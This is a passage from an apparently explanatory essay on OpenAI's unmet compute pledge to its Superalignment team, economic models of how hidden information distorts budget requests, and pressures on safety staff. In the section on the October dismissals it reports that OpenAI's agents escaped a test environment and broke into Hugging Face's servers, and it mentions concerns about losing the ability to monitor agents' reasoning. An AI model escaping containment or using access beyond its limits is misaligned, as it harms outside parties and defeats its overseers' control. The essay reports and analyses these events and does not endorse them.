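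Tech Brew doesn't specify whether the 1 to 2% is a share of the 2023 stock or of OpenAI's capacity at the time. If it is a share of the 2023 stock, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of the 20% it expected. If it is a share of capacity at the time, the 20% has to be adjusted for growth. If capacity tripled each year at a steady rate, it would have been about 2.5 times as large by May 2024, and 20% of the 2023 stock would have been 8% of the total, still far more than the team's share. But 5% of the 2023 stock would have been 2% of the total, close to what the team reportedly had at the end.

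The figure confirms the main claim of Kahn's sources, that the team got nowhere near 20%, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge on every reading of it. The confirmation may not be independent, because the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people. The second-hand accounts include no response from OpenAI to the figure, but they quote Altman as saying that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (the prevention of risks to humanity's survival), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI still counting compute towards superintelligence alignment, though one puzzled representative's answer is weak evidence about a budget.

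The trial in which Sutskever testified added little about the compute promise. Elon Musk had sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, also testified and described the Superalignment team's purpose, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict does not show whether the company kept its promise on compute, because the suit was about OpenAI's mission and its change from a nonprofit.

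### What a checkable pledge would have specified

Most of the dispute comes from details that OpenAI could have settled in July 2023 with another paragraph.

| Detail | What OpenAI wrote | What would have allowed a check |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date" | A number of chips on a stated date, and whether it includes chips on order |
| Schedule | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for each quarter |
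| Recipient | "This effort", with many teams contributing | A named budget holder, and a successor if the team closes |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment | Examples of projects that count and that don't, and a rule for mixed ones |
| Chip quality | Nothing | The types of chip, or a conversion into a common unit |
| Verification | Nothing | Regular totals, and a named person outside the budget process to check them |

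Even if the promise covered only compute secured as of 2023, its size depended on what OpenAI counted as "secured". A company can secure chips by installing them or by signing a contract for delivery two years later. If OpenAI's total included contracts for future delivery, 20% of it could have been much more than a fifth of the chips then running. The safety team probably didn't know the total, so it couldn't have calculated how much compute it was owed, even with an agreed schedule.

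Chip quality matters because old chips are slower and may have too little memory to run the newest models efficiently. If a team has 2% of a company's chips, but each does a third as much work as the company's other chips, the team has only about 0.7% of the computing power. If the New Yorker's remark about old hardware is right, a percentage based on the number of chips would overstate the OpenAI team's share of computing power.

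The team's own members were best placed to report a shortfall, but they had strong reasons to keep quiet. Departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed OpenAI to take back equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Altman said that he hadn't known of the provision and that OpenAI had never used it, and Kwon promised in his letter to the senators not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except where they bound both sides. By then the team no longer existed. If someone independent of the budget process had reported the team's compute each quarter, the shortfall would have been clear by the autumn of 2023, without any employee having to risk their equity.

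A more exact pledge has drawbacks for the company. Competitors can use chip totals to work out how large a model it can train, and a fixed schedule prevents it from moving chips when a project fails or a better one appears. OpenAI could have kept the totals from competitors by giving them to an auditor and publishing only the ratio. The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid, because a promise that leadership can revise every quarter gives a safety team little more than an ordinary budget does.

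### Why motives remain unclear

The evidence that the team received far less compute than it expected is fairly strong. Leike described the shortage under his own name, half a dozen people gave Kahn a consistent account of its size, and OpenAI has not published a competing figure. There is much less evidence about why it happened.

Executives may have wanted the publicity and never intended to deliver the compute. Or they may have meant the promise in July 2023 and abandoned it as demand for ChatGPT and the next models grew. They might also have held the board crisis against Sutskever's team, or thought its research less promising than the alternatives. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote of "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing", which Kahn took to mean more work on models in development and less on theories about future ones. Altman later told the New Yorker that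 his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. He defended his changing positions by saying that things in the field change extremely quickly. These remarks are consistent with a disagreement over research, but executives who never took the pledge seriously might also have made them.

The refusals alone don't distinguish between these explanations. Kahn's sources knew how often executives turned down the Superalignment team, but his article gives no refusal rate for other teams. If most teams lost most of their flex requests in the winter of 2023, the cause was probably a general shortage, but if other teams usually got their chips, the refusals would look much more like a decision about this team or its research. The Financial Times later reported that researchers outside language models were also refused compute. This makes a general preference for the main products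 more plausible, but the report describes events two years afterwards. The budgets from July to November 2023 would be more informative than refusal rates. A low allocation in the first quarter would rule out the board crisis as the original cause, and a written schedule from that summer with most of the compute in the fourth year would support OpenAI's claim that it was keeping its word.

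## How does hidden information distort a budget request?

Executives who can't check what a team needs sometimes refuse useful work, even if they take safety seriously and have spare chips. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in government departments and the divisions of large companies. Their models leave out a great deal, but they show how a request can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith.

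### A bureau that knows its own costs

The best-known model comes from the economist William Niskanen, who published it in a 1968 article, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, and expanded it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. It concerns a bureau, such as a government department, and a sponsor, such as a legislature, that pays for the bureau's work. In the article, Niskanen assumed that the head of the bureau wants the largest budget available, provided it covers the cost of the promised work, because salary, power and reputation all rise with the budget. He thought the assumption also suited officials who care less about money than about making changes in the public interest. It would also fit a safety lead who cares only about reducing risk, since more chips and staff allow more work on risk.

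The sponsor pays one total sum for a package of work, not a price per unit. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), the 1971 book begins with passive sponsors and only later gives their officers a more active role. Only the bureau knows its costs. According to Bendor and Moe (1985), it also has the advantage of knowing exactly how much the sponsor values its services.

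In Niskanen's numerical example, the first unit of work is worth 200 to the sponsor and each further unit is worth 1 less. If the bureau is a safety team and the units are tests, Q tests are worth 200Q − 0.5Q² and cost 75Q + 0.25Q², so each extra test costs more than the one before. A team that wants the largest budget will offer a package in which the surplus from the early tests offsets the losses on later ones, which cost more than they are worth. The largest package the sponsor would still accept is about 167 tests, which are worth 19,444 and cost the same. The sponsor gains nothing, although it could have gained 5,208 by buying about 83 tests at cost.

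This bureau is too large, but an auditor would find no waste, because it does every test as cheaply as it can. Budget slack, the part of a budget that exceeds what the work needs, appears only when the sponsor values the work more. If the first test is worth 400 instead of 200, the budget reaches its maximum of 80,000 at 400 tests. Those tests cost 70,000, and the other 10,000 is slack. Niskanen noted that a bureau in this position has no incentive to know or reveal its minimum costs. A safety team of this kind would have the least reason to look for cheaper tests when leadership was most worried about the risks.

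There are good reasons to doubt the model even for governments. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argued that the result holds only if the bureau can charge the sponsor the full value of every unit, which few sellers can do. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) tested the theory's predictions about the demand for public services and about the public sector's demand for labour, and found that existing research supported neither set.

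The model also fits a safety team badly because Niskanen's bureau knows what the sponsor would pay and can therefore offer the largest package the sponsor would accept. A safety team in an AI company usually sees little beyond its own allocation.

### A sponsor that hides what it would pay

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, thought it odd that a sponsor would tell the bureau its valuation and then let the bureau choose. They kept Niskanen's value and cost curves, but their sponsor, a legislative committee, makes the final decision and pays a flat price per unit. The committee can reveal its demand, meaning how many units it would buy at each price, before the bureau states its costs. Or it can conceal its demand and make the bureau first state how much it would deliver at each possible price.

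When the sponsor conceals its demand, the team does best to report its true costs. In Niskanen's example, at a price of 100 per test, the team can do 100 tests and gets a budget of 10,000. If it exaggerates its costs and claims it could do only 80, its budget falls to 8,000. If it promises 120, it receives 12,000 for work that costs 12,600 and can't deliver. The same reasoning applies at every price, and the team doesn't know which price the sponsor will choose, so it has no basis for misstating how many tests it could do at some prices and not others. The sponsor then picks the combination it prefers, which is about 83 tests at a price of 95.8 each.

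With Niskanen's numbers, the formulas give these results:

| Procedure | Tests | Budget | Sponsor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand revealed, one total sum (Niskanen) | 167 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Demand revealed, price per test | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Demand concealed, price per test | 83 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

Most of the sponsor's gain here comes from paying per test, and hiding its valuation adds only 208. Hiding the valuation matters far more when there is no price per test. Miller and Moe show that a bureau that knows the sponsor's valuation and can propose any package will claim that its costs equal that valuation, which brings back Niskanen's result. A bureau that doesn't know the valuation still reports its true costs.

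Whether a team reports its costs honestly depends on what it wants. Miller and Moe point out that an official who values slack rather than a larger budget behaves like a private contractor seeking a profit. Under concealed demand, such a team would report a cost schedule higher than its true one. In the example, the sponsor would buy 62.5 tests for 6,641, of which 977 would be slack. Safety researchers might well value some slack, since spare chips let them try ideas that nobody has approved.

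A safety team that can't see the budget is closer to the bureau in Miller and Moe's concealed case than to the one in Niskanen's. But Miller and Moe's committee hides only how much it values the work and can always pay for it, while an AI company's leadership may also hide how many chips it has. And concealment helps the committee only because the bureau submits a schedule of what it would deliver at each budget. If a team at OpenAI named a single amount when it asked for flex compute, the executives learned what that amount would buy, but not what half or twice as much would have bought.

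Each final decision reveals something about what the sponsor would pay, so the bureau may work it out over time. Miller and Moe expected past decisions to become a less useful guide as the sponsor's membership and priorities changed. The same is probably true at an AI company whose computing capacity grows severalfold in a year, since last year's refusals reflect a shortage that may have eased or moved elsewhere.

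### When the request is only talk

Miller and Moe's bureau has to deliver what it promises, so it loses something by submitting a false schedule. A safety team risks no such loss with much of what it tells leadership. If the team says that a risk is serious and that the work needs 500 chips, and nobody can check, the statement is cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that the listener must judge by the sender's motives.

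Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both. In the simplest version, the team's need is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Leadership, the receiver, wants to provide exactly what the team needs, while the team, the sender, always wants a fixed amount more, say 0.1. Both sides know this. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the allocation and its own ideal, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1, whether the allocation is too high or too low.

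An exact figure can't be credible under these assumptions. If leadership believed every figure, a team that needed 0.4 would ask for 0.5. Leadership would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the team would ask for 0.6, and so on. The team can still be believed if it is less precise. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", and leadership takes "low" to mean a need below 0.3 and "high" to mean a need above it. Leadership then grants the middle of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

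The team has no reason to lie about which range it is in. If it needs 0.25, it would like 0.35, which is closer to the 0.15 it receives for saying "low" than to the 0.65 it receives for saying "high". If it needs 0.35, it would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65. If it needs exactly 0.3, it would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. A dividing line at 0.5 wouldn't work, though it would seem fairer, because a team that needs 0.45 would like 0.55, and would rather say "high" and receive 0.75 than say "low" and receive 0.25.

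With two messages, the dividing line between them is at 0.5 minus twice the bias, where the bias is the extra amount the team wants. With a bias of 0.1, at most two different messages can be credible. With a bias of 0.05, the team could use three, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. At 0.25, the line for two messages reaches zero, so only one message is left and it conveys nothing, however honest the team wants to be.

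Leadership still gains a lot from two rough messages. If it heard nothing, it would always choose 0.5, and its average squared error would be 0.083. With "low" and "high" the error falls to 0.031. But if leadership let the team choose, every allocation would be 0.1 too high by leadership's standards, and the average squared error would be only 0.01. So in this example leadership does better by handing over the decision than by listening and then deciding. The same is true even at a bias of 0.25, where the error is 0.0625 if the team decides and 0.083 if leadership decides without information. This is one argument for small pools of compute that a team can use without asking. It depends on the bias staying the same when nobody checks, and on the extra chips not being urgently needed elsewhere.

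The two sides may fail to communicate even the two messages. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message doesn't depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's decision doesn't depend on the message. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If leadership ignores the safety team's warnings, the team gains nothing by making them accurate, and leadership is right to ignore inaccurate warnings. A company could get stuck in this equilibrium after a few exaggerated requests or careless refusals.

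*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that several rounds of talk improve the outcome for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35, so the limit of 0.25 applies only to a single message. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that some chance of garbled messages can also help, and reviews work on impartial mediators. In one of its examples, from the economist Roger Myerson, the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The receiver can't tell a lost pigeon from one that was never released, so silence doesn't lead to an extreme response, and the sender becomes willing to reveal more. An AI company seems unlikely to run its budget round this way, but a trusted go-between who passes on only part of what each side says might have a similar effect.

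Managers can have a motive to overstate without being vain or wanting to build an empire. *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (2006) models division managers whose job is to create profitable projects. In the model, incentives to do this well also bias managers towards their own divisions and give them a motive to overstate. A company that hires people who care intensely about AI risk, and rewards them for finding it, should expect a similar bias. Measuring how much real people pad their requests takes experiments.

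The problem changes when leadership can check a safety team's evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If a safety team could have shown a test record and doesn't, leadership can reasonably suspect that the record is weak. Teams with strong evidence therefore have a reason to show it, and so do teams with moderately strong evidence, because leadership might otherwise assume theirs is the weakest. Disclosure works for a danger the team has already observed in a model, but much less well for one it expects in a model nobody has trained yet.

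### Why a sensible leader refuses good work

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the leader can't promise in advance how to respond to a message. A leader who can set a rule before hearing the request has more options, but some of the best rules involve refusing work that is worth its cost. In *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, Antle and Eppen (1985) asked why companies often give divisions more than their tasks require and yet turn down profitable projects. They called the excess "organisational slack" and the refusals "rationing", and showed that one sensible policy can lead to both when the people asking for money know more than the people providing it.

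Suppose a safety project is worth 12 to the company and costs either 6 or 10, so it is worth doing either way. Only the team knows the actual cost. If leadership agrees to pay 10 whenever the team says the cost is 10, a team with a cost of 6 will also say 10 and keep 4 as slack, so leadership gains 2 from every project. If leadership instead caps the budget at 6, it gains 6 when the cost is low and nothing when the cost is high, because the team can't do the work for 6. If the probability of a low cost is q, leadership gains 6q on average with the cap, which is more than 2 whenever q is above one third.

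At q = ½, leadership gains an average of 3 under the cap and 2 under the generous rule. If it knew the true cost, it would gain 4. It loses 1 of this through refused projects under the cap, or 2 through slack under the generous rule. No compromise beats the cap in this example. If leadership approved a claim of 10 half the time, a low-cost team would need at least 2 of slack to admit its true cost, and the average gain would be 2.5.

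Antle and Eppen express the best policy as a hurdle rate, the minimum return a project must offer, and find that this rate should be higher than the company's cost of capital. In the example, a project that costs 10 and is worth 12 returns 20%, but under the cap of 6 leadership rejects it even if capital costs the company nothing. An outsider who saw only the refusal might conclude that leadership placed no value on the work, and the team, which knows the true cost is 10, could easily conclude the same.

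The cap works only if leadership sticks to it. Once a team has turned down 6, leadership knows the cost is 10 and could gain 2 by paying it. But if teams expect leadership to give in, those with a cost of 6 will also hold out for 10. *Multi-Stage Resource Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* extends Antle and Eppen's model to two stages and assumes that leadership commits to its rule for both at the start. If leadership commits only to the rule for the first stage, the problem effectively reduces to a single stage. Leadership that revises priorities every few weeks probably can't make such commitments, so a strict cap may cause resentment without producing honest cost estimates.

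Slack also has some value. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-Up Problem, and Information System Design* describes a manager who searches harder for good projects because finding one may leave some slack to enjoy. In a safety team, the prospect of spare chips could encourage people to look for problems that leadership hasn't asked about. An audit that revealed every project's exact cost would remove the reason for the cap in the example, but it could weaken the motive to search.

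A company can also learn about need by charging for resources. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, consider a company whose division managers each know how productive a resource would be in their own division. Headquarters can't rely on asking them, because managers care how much they receive. With more of the resource, a manager can produce the same output with less effort, and headquarters can't observe the effort. When headquarters can produce enough of the resource for everyone, the best system is a schedule of internal prices from which each manager chooses. The company pays each manager a fixed amount minus the cost, at the chosen price, of the resources the manager receives.

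A simpler example shows why charging managers for chips reveals more than asking whether they need them. Suppose ten extra chips would save one manager effort worth 50 and another effort worth 20. Both will say they need the chips, but if taking them reduces a manager's pay by 30, only the first will do so. Former Google Brain researchers described credits for chip time that relied on a similar principle, although researchers spent an allowance rather than their own pay.

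Prices suit safety work less well. In Harris, Kriebel and Raviv's model, headquarters can see what each division produces, but a company can't easily see how much danger a safety team has prevented. A safety manager who personally paid for chips would have a reason to run fewer tests, and the resulting harm might not appear for years, if at all. The company could give the team a separate allowance that it can spend only on compute, as Google Brain did, but someone would still have to decide how large it should be, which is the original problem.

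### A team that cannot see the budget

Economists have written much more about teams that hide their costs than about leaders who hide their budgets. *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices* describes an extensive literature on "bottom-up" budgeting, in which headquarters responds to requests from better-informed units below it. In an AI company, the safety team lacks information too, because it doesn't know how large leadership's budget is.

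Suppose leadership can spare some amount of compute between 0 and 100 units, with every amount equally likely. The team knows this range but not the actual amount. Each unit, up to 100, is worth the same to the team. If leadership can spare as much as the team requests, it grants the request in full, and otherwise the team gets nothing.

A larger request brings more compute if it succeeds but is less likely to succeed. A request for 80 units has a 20% chance of success and a request for 20 has an 80% chance, so either one yields 16 units on average. The best single request is 50, which succeeds half the time and yields 25 on average. If the team knew how much compute was spare, it would ask for exactly that amount and receive 50 on average. Not knowing therefore halves what the team can expect to receive, even though leadership is willing to give it everything that's spare.

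The team can recover part of the loss by submitting tiers. Suppose it explains what it would do with 25, 50 or 75 units, and leadership grants the largest tier that fits. The team gets nothing if less than 25 is available, and 25, 50 or 75 with a probability of one quarter each, for an average of 37.5. Each additional tier helps less. Four evenly spaced tiers would yield an average of 40 and nine would yield 45, but the team would have to write a plan for each tier. A tiered request is a rough version of the schedule that Miller and Moe's bureau submits, and it gives leadership similar information.

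However, a leader who wants to save compute may pick the lowest tier. The team then gets 25 units whenever at least 25 are available. That averages 18.75 units, less than the team would average with a single request for 50. The choice of tiers therefore depends on which tier the team expects its leaders to pick.

| What the team submits | Average if leadership grants the largest tier that fits | Average if leadership grants the smallest tier |
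|---|---|---|
| 50 only | 25 | 25 |
| 25, 50 or 75 | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| 50 or 75 | 31.25 | 25 |

The three-tier list beats a single request if the chance of a saving leader is below two thirds. A list with only 50 and 75 units is never worse than the single request, because its lowest tier is the amount the team would have asked for anyway, and it beats the three-tier list if the chance of a saving leader is above one half. But with the two-tier list, the team gets nothing when between 25 and 50 units are available, which matters a great deal for work that has to run every day, such as monitoring. If the smallest useful experiment needs 40 units, a tier of 25 only lets leadership say yes without giving the team enough to run it.

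These numbers depend on the rule that a request above capacity gets nothing. If leadership instead trimmed every request to what it could spare, the team would always do best to ask for 100, and leadership could no longer learn anything about the team's needs from its request. A hidden budget can therefore make a team ask for too little or too much, depending on how leadership treats requests it can't meet in full.

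### When the harm falls on outsiders

All these models simplify what people know. A safety team often can't tell how many tests it would take to find a danger, so even an honest estimate may be badly wrong. Leadership may also have its own experts, which makes the team's claims easier to check than in the models. These differences change the size of the distortions. A more serious problem is who loses when leadership refuses a good request.

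In most of the examples, the company bears the whole loss when leadership makes a mistake. If leadership rejects a project worth 12, the company loses the 12. But if an unsafe AI system helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, many of the victims will have no connection to the company. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation would shift some of the loss back to the company, and executives may care about the victims for their own sake. These are unlikely to make leadership account for all of the harm, particularly in a disaster larger than the company could ever pay for.

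Suppose that in Niskanen's example, half the value of each test goes to outsiders and leadership counts only the other half. Society would still do best with about 83 tests, but under concealed demand leadership would now choose 25. Even a team with all the advantages of Niskanen's bureau could get only 50, because leadership would reject any larger package. In this example, once leadership counts less than about 60% of the value, even the most powerful budget-maximising team gets too few tests. We therefore can't assume that Niskanen's warning about oversized bureaus applies to safety teams without evidence that leadership counts most of the benefit.

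Miller and Moe found something similar for legislatures. Their basic model assumes, as Niskanen's does, that the sponsor values the bureau's work as much as society does. When they let the group with the deciding votes value the work less than the legislature as a whole does, the bureau produced too little, and in the extreme case nothing. Neither competition nor private contractors solved the problem, because the people who approved the budget set the limit.

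The case for refusing good work is also weaker when the work protects people outside the company. Suppose the project that is worth 12 to the company would also prevent 20 of harm to outsiders. Leadership still gains from a cap of 6 whenever the chance of a low cost is above one third. If it counted the benefit to outsiders, paying 10 would yield 22 every time, while the cap would yield 26 when the cost was low and nothing otherwise. The cap would then be better only if the chance of a low cost was above about 85%. Between those two figures, the cap benefits the company but leaves people as a whole worse off. Antle and Eppen still explain why leaders who can't see a project's true cost turn down worthwhile work, but a policy that is efficient for the company may not be efficient for society.

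Other uses of the same chips can also benefit outsiders. If a company gives compute to a model that helps doctors or scientists, it captures only part of that value through its prices, so leadership may undervalue that project too. The conclusion that safety work gets too little therefore depends on leadership ignoring a larger share of its benefits than of the benefits of products. That seems likely for rare disasters, since customers pay for useful products but nobody pays the company for preventing a catastrophe. Still, this is a judgement about the particular work, and it can't be settled with any of these models.

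The arithmetic of tiers still holds as long as leadership grants the largest tier that fits. Leadership that ignores harm to outsiders will more often prefer the smallest tier, which strengthens the case for leaving out tiers too small to be useful. Crawford and Sobel's limit on cheap talk also still applies, because it depends on how far apart the two sides are and not on which of them is right. But leadership can't tell from the request why the two sides differ. A team that wants 0.5 where leadership would give 0.4 may be asking for 0.1 more than it needs, or it may be counting 0.1 for harm to outsiders that leadership has left out.

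## What pushes safety staff to ask for too much or too little?

Most formal models of budgeting assume that a team asks for whatever would bring it the most. Staff in an AI company also have to think about their reputation, their jobs, their shares and how much time they can spare for an argument. Some of these pressures lead them to ask for more than the work needs, and others to ask for less or not at all.

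### Padding and lobbying

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky interviewed about 160 US officials, budget staff and members of Congress for *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). He found that agencies padded their requests because they expected cuts, and that reviewers made cuts because they expected padding. A team that needs 100 chips and expects leadership to cut 20% has to ask for 125. If other teams do this and leadership cuts every request by 20%, a team that asks for the 100 it needs gets 80. Padding can therefore spread through a company even when nobody wants more than they need.

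Wildavsky also found that agencies lost reviewers' confidence if they repeatedly asked for far more than they got, so experienced officials asked for only somewhat more than they expected to get. They could judge how much to ask for because each year's budget was usually close to the previous year's. A fast-growing AI company has no such baseline, so a safety team there could ask for an absurd-looking amount without realizing it.

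Lobbying takes time away from other work even if every figure in the request is accurate. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that when executives have discretion over something employees care about, employees spend working time trying to sway them. The company loses that time even if the executives decide correctly. It can reduce the loss by limiting executives' discretion or closing some channels of communication, but then it also loses useful information.

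Suppose two teams want the same block of chips, and each assigns one person full time to winning it. If both stopped lobbying, the outcome might be the same and each would get a worker back, but a team that stopped alone would risk losing the chips. The lobbying takes 0.5% of the staff of a 200-person product team and 10% of a ten-person safety team, so a small team may decide that it can't spare anyone to compete.

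There is some evidence of this kind of competition at OpenAI. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, one person familiar with the company's research said that for anyone outside the central teams, "it becomes increasingly political". A former senior employee said that people doing other kinds of research always felt like second-class citizens. Neither quotation mentions safety work.

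### What people do when nobody can check

Accounting researchers study padding in laboratories, where they can set or measure the true figure themselves.

S. Mark Young's *Participative Budgeting* (1985) describes an early experiment in which participants helped set the production target that determined their pay, so an easy target meant more money. They built in slack, and the more risk-averse participants built in more. Young also found signs that social pressure to be candid reduced slack. The result on risk suggests that padding can have an innocent motive, since a safety lead who would be blamed if the chips ran out halfway through an evaluation has good reason to ask for spare capacity.

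*Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001), by John Evans, Lynn Hannan and colleagues, tested whether people overstate costs as much as they can. In three experiments, participants played managers who alone knew a project's cost. They reported a cost to the firm and kept the difference if they overstated it. A purely selfish manager would have reported the highest cost the firm would accept. Many participants instead gave up money to report the true cost, or overstated it by less than they could have. Participants generally didn't lie more when lying paid more, but they were less honest under a contract that gave the manager a smaller share of the gains. If this carries over to AI companies, a safety team that thinks it gets an unfair share will pad its requests more.

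Later experiments found that honesty weakens under some conditions. *The Effect of Honesty and Superior Authority on Budget Proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) varied who had the final say. Having to state the cost as a fact reduced padding when the subordinate's proposal was final, but not when the superior could reject it, perhaps because people then saw the request as a bid in a negotiation. AI companies are closer to the second case, since executives can refuse. *Shared Interest and Honesty in Budget Reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012) found that managers were less honest when a colleague also benefited from the padding. Padding may feel more like loyalty than greed to a safety lead, because the spare chips go to the team and to a cause the team considers urgent.

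Most participants in budgeting experiments like these are students playing for small sums. A safety lead who deals with the same executives every quarter risks much more by exaggerating. The experiments also require everyone to submit a budget, so participants can't decide that asking isn't worth the trouble.

### Reasons to hold back

Two interview studies describe what it is like to ask for attention and resources for this kind of work. Both were done before the industry reached its present scale, and they cover staff working on responsible AI or AI ethics, a field that has focused more on problems such as unfair treatment than on catastrophic risks.

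Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Companies often acted only in response to outside pressure, such as bad press. Individuals did much of the work on their own initiative and got little credit for it under the usual performance measures. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers and described three obstacles. Product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

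Three obstacles give safety staff a reason to ask for less. Just before a launch, asking for two more weeks of testing means asking everyone else to wait, which can easily look obstructive. If the benefits are hard to measure, the request looks weak beside a sales forecast. After a reorganisation, the manager who understood the last request may have moved to another team. OpenAI's safety staff have been through several reorganisations since 2024, so at least the third obstacle probably still exists there.

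People also ask for less when they expect a refusal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its users, and that it wouldn't have enough compute for even those two. He was talking about products, but an employee with an unrelated research idea could reasonably conclude that there was no point in asking. If a good proposal takes 40 hours to write, each approval takes an average of 80 hours of work when the chance of success is 50%, and 800 hours when it is 5%.

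A safety team can improve its chances of getting resources by proposing work that also helps products. The Irish Times reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 and suggested that the company was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted it. Cunningham didn't work on safety, but a safety team that expects similar treatment might propose a filter that annoys fewer customers before it proposes a search for hidden flaws in the next model. Its request could be just as large but leave out the work the team considers most important.

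### Jobs, shares and the October dismissals

Much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares, which employees receive over several years and often lose if they leave early. Suppose an employee is due $3 million in shares, and pressing an unwelcome request raises the chance of losing the job before receiving them by two percentage points. The employee alone bears the expected loss of $60,000, while most of the request's benefit goes to other people. Shares can also encourage staff to ask for more, since a disaster that ruined the company would make them worthless. But one employee's request does little to change the company's future, and it could greatly affect the employee's own.

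Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, gave up his equity in 2024 so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. By his own account, the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Current staff face less of that pressure because of the promise Kwon made to the senators later that year.

Safety staff may worry about their jobs. According to CNN (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her because she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

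A larger dispute began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed safety researcher Tomek Korbak and alignment researchers Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach.

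Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying Balesni had worked on commitments across companies to keep AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

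On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and continued to invest "significant resources" in monitorability. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes their full statement.

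Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI fired the three and gave the handling of information as the reason. The public doesn't know what the information was, who received it or which rule applied. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, argued that the type of information was crucial to whether the dismissals were justified. In press accounts, neither side connects the dismissals with a request for compute or staff.

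The dismissals could still affect such requests. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and only people still at OpenAI could confirm it. But even a justified dismissal can discourage others if the company won't explain it, because they can't tell which conduct to avoid. Someone who wants chips to study a loss of monitorability might now wonder whether it is wise to press for them.

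Some researchers have much more freedom. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which draws on a report by Axios, describes pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable share terms, and considerable freedom to speak in public. According to Axios, elite researchers have unusual influence over company policy. People that wealthy and sought after can risk annoying an executive. A junior evaluator or a writer of usage rules probably can't, and may not want to try.

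### Too busy to ask

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he considered necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

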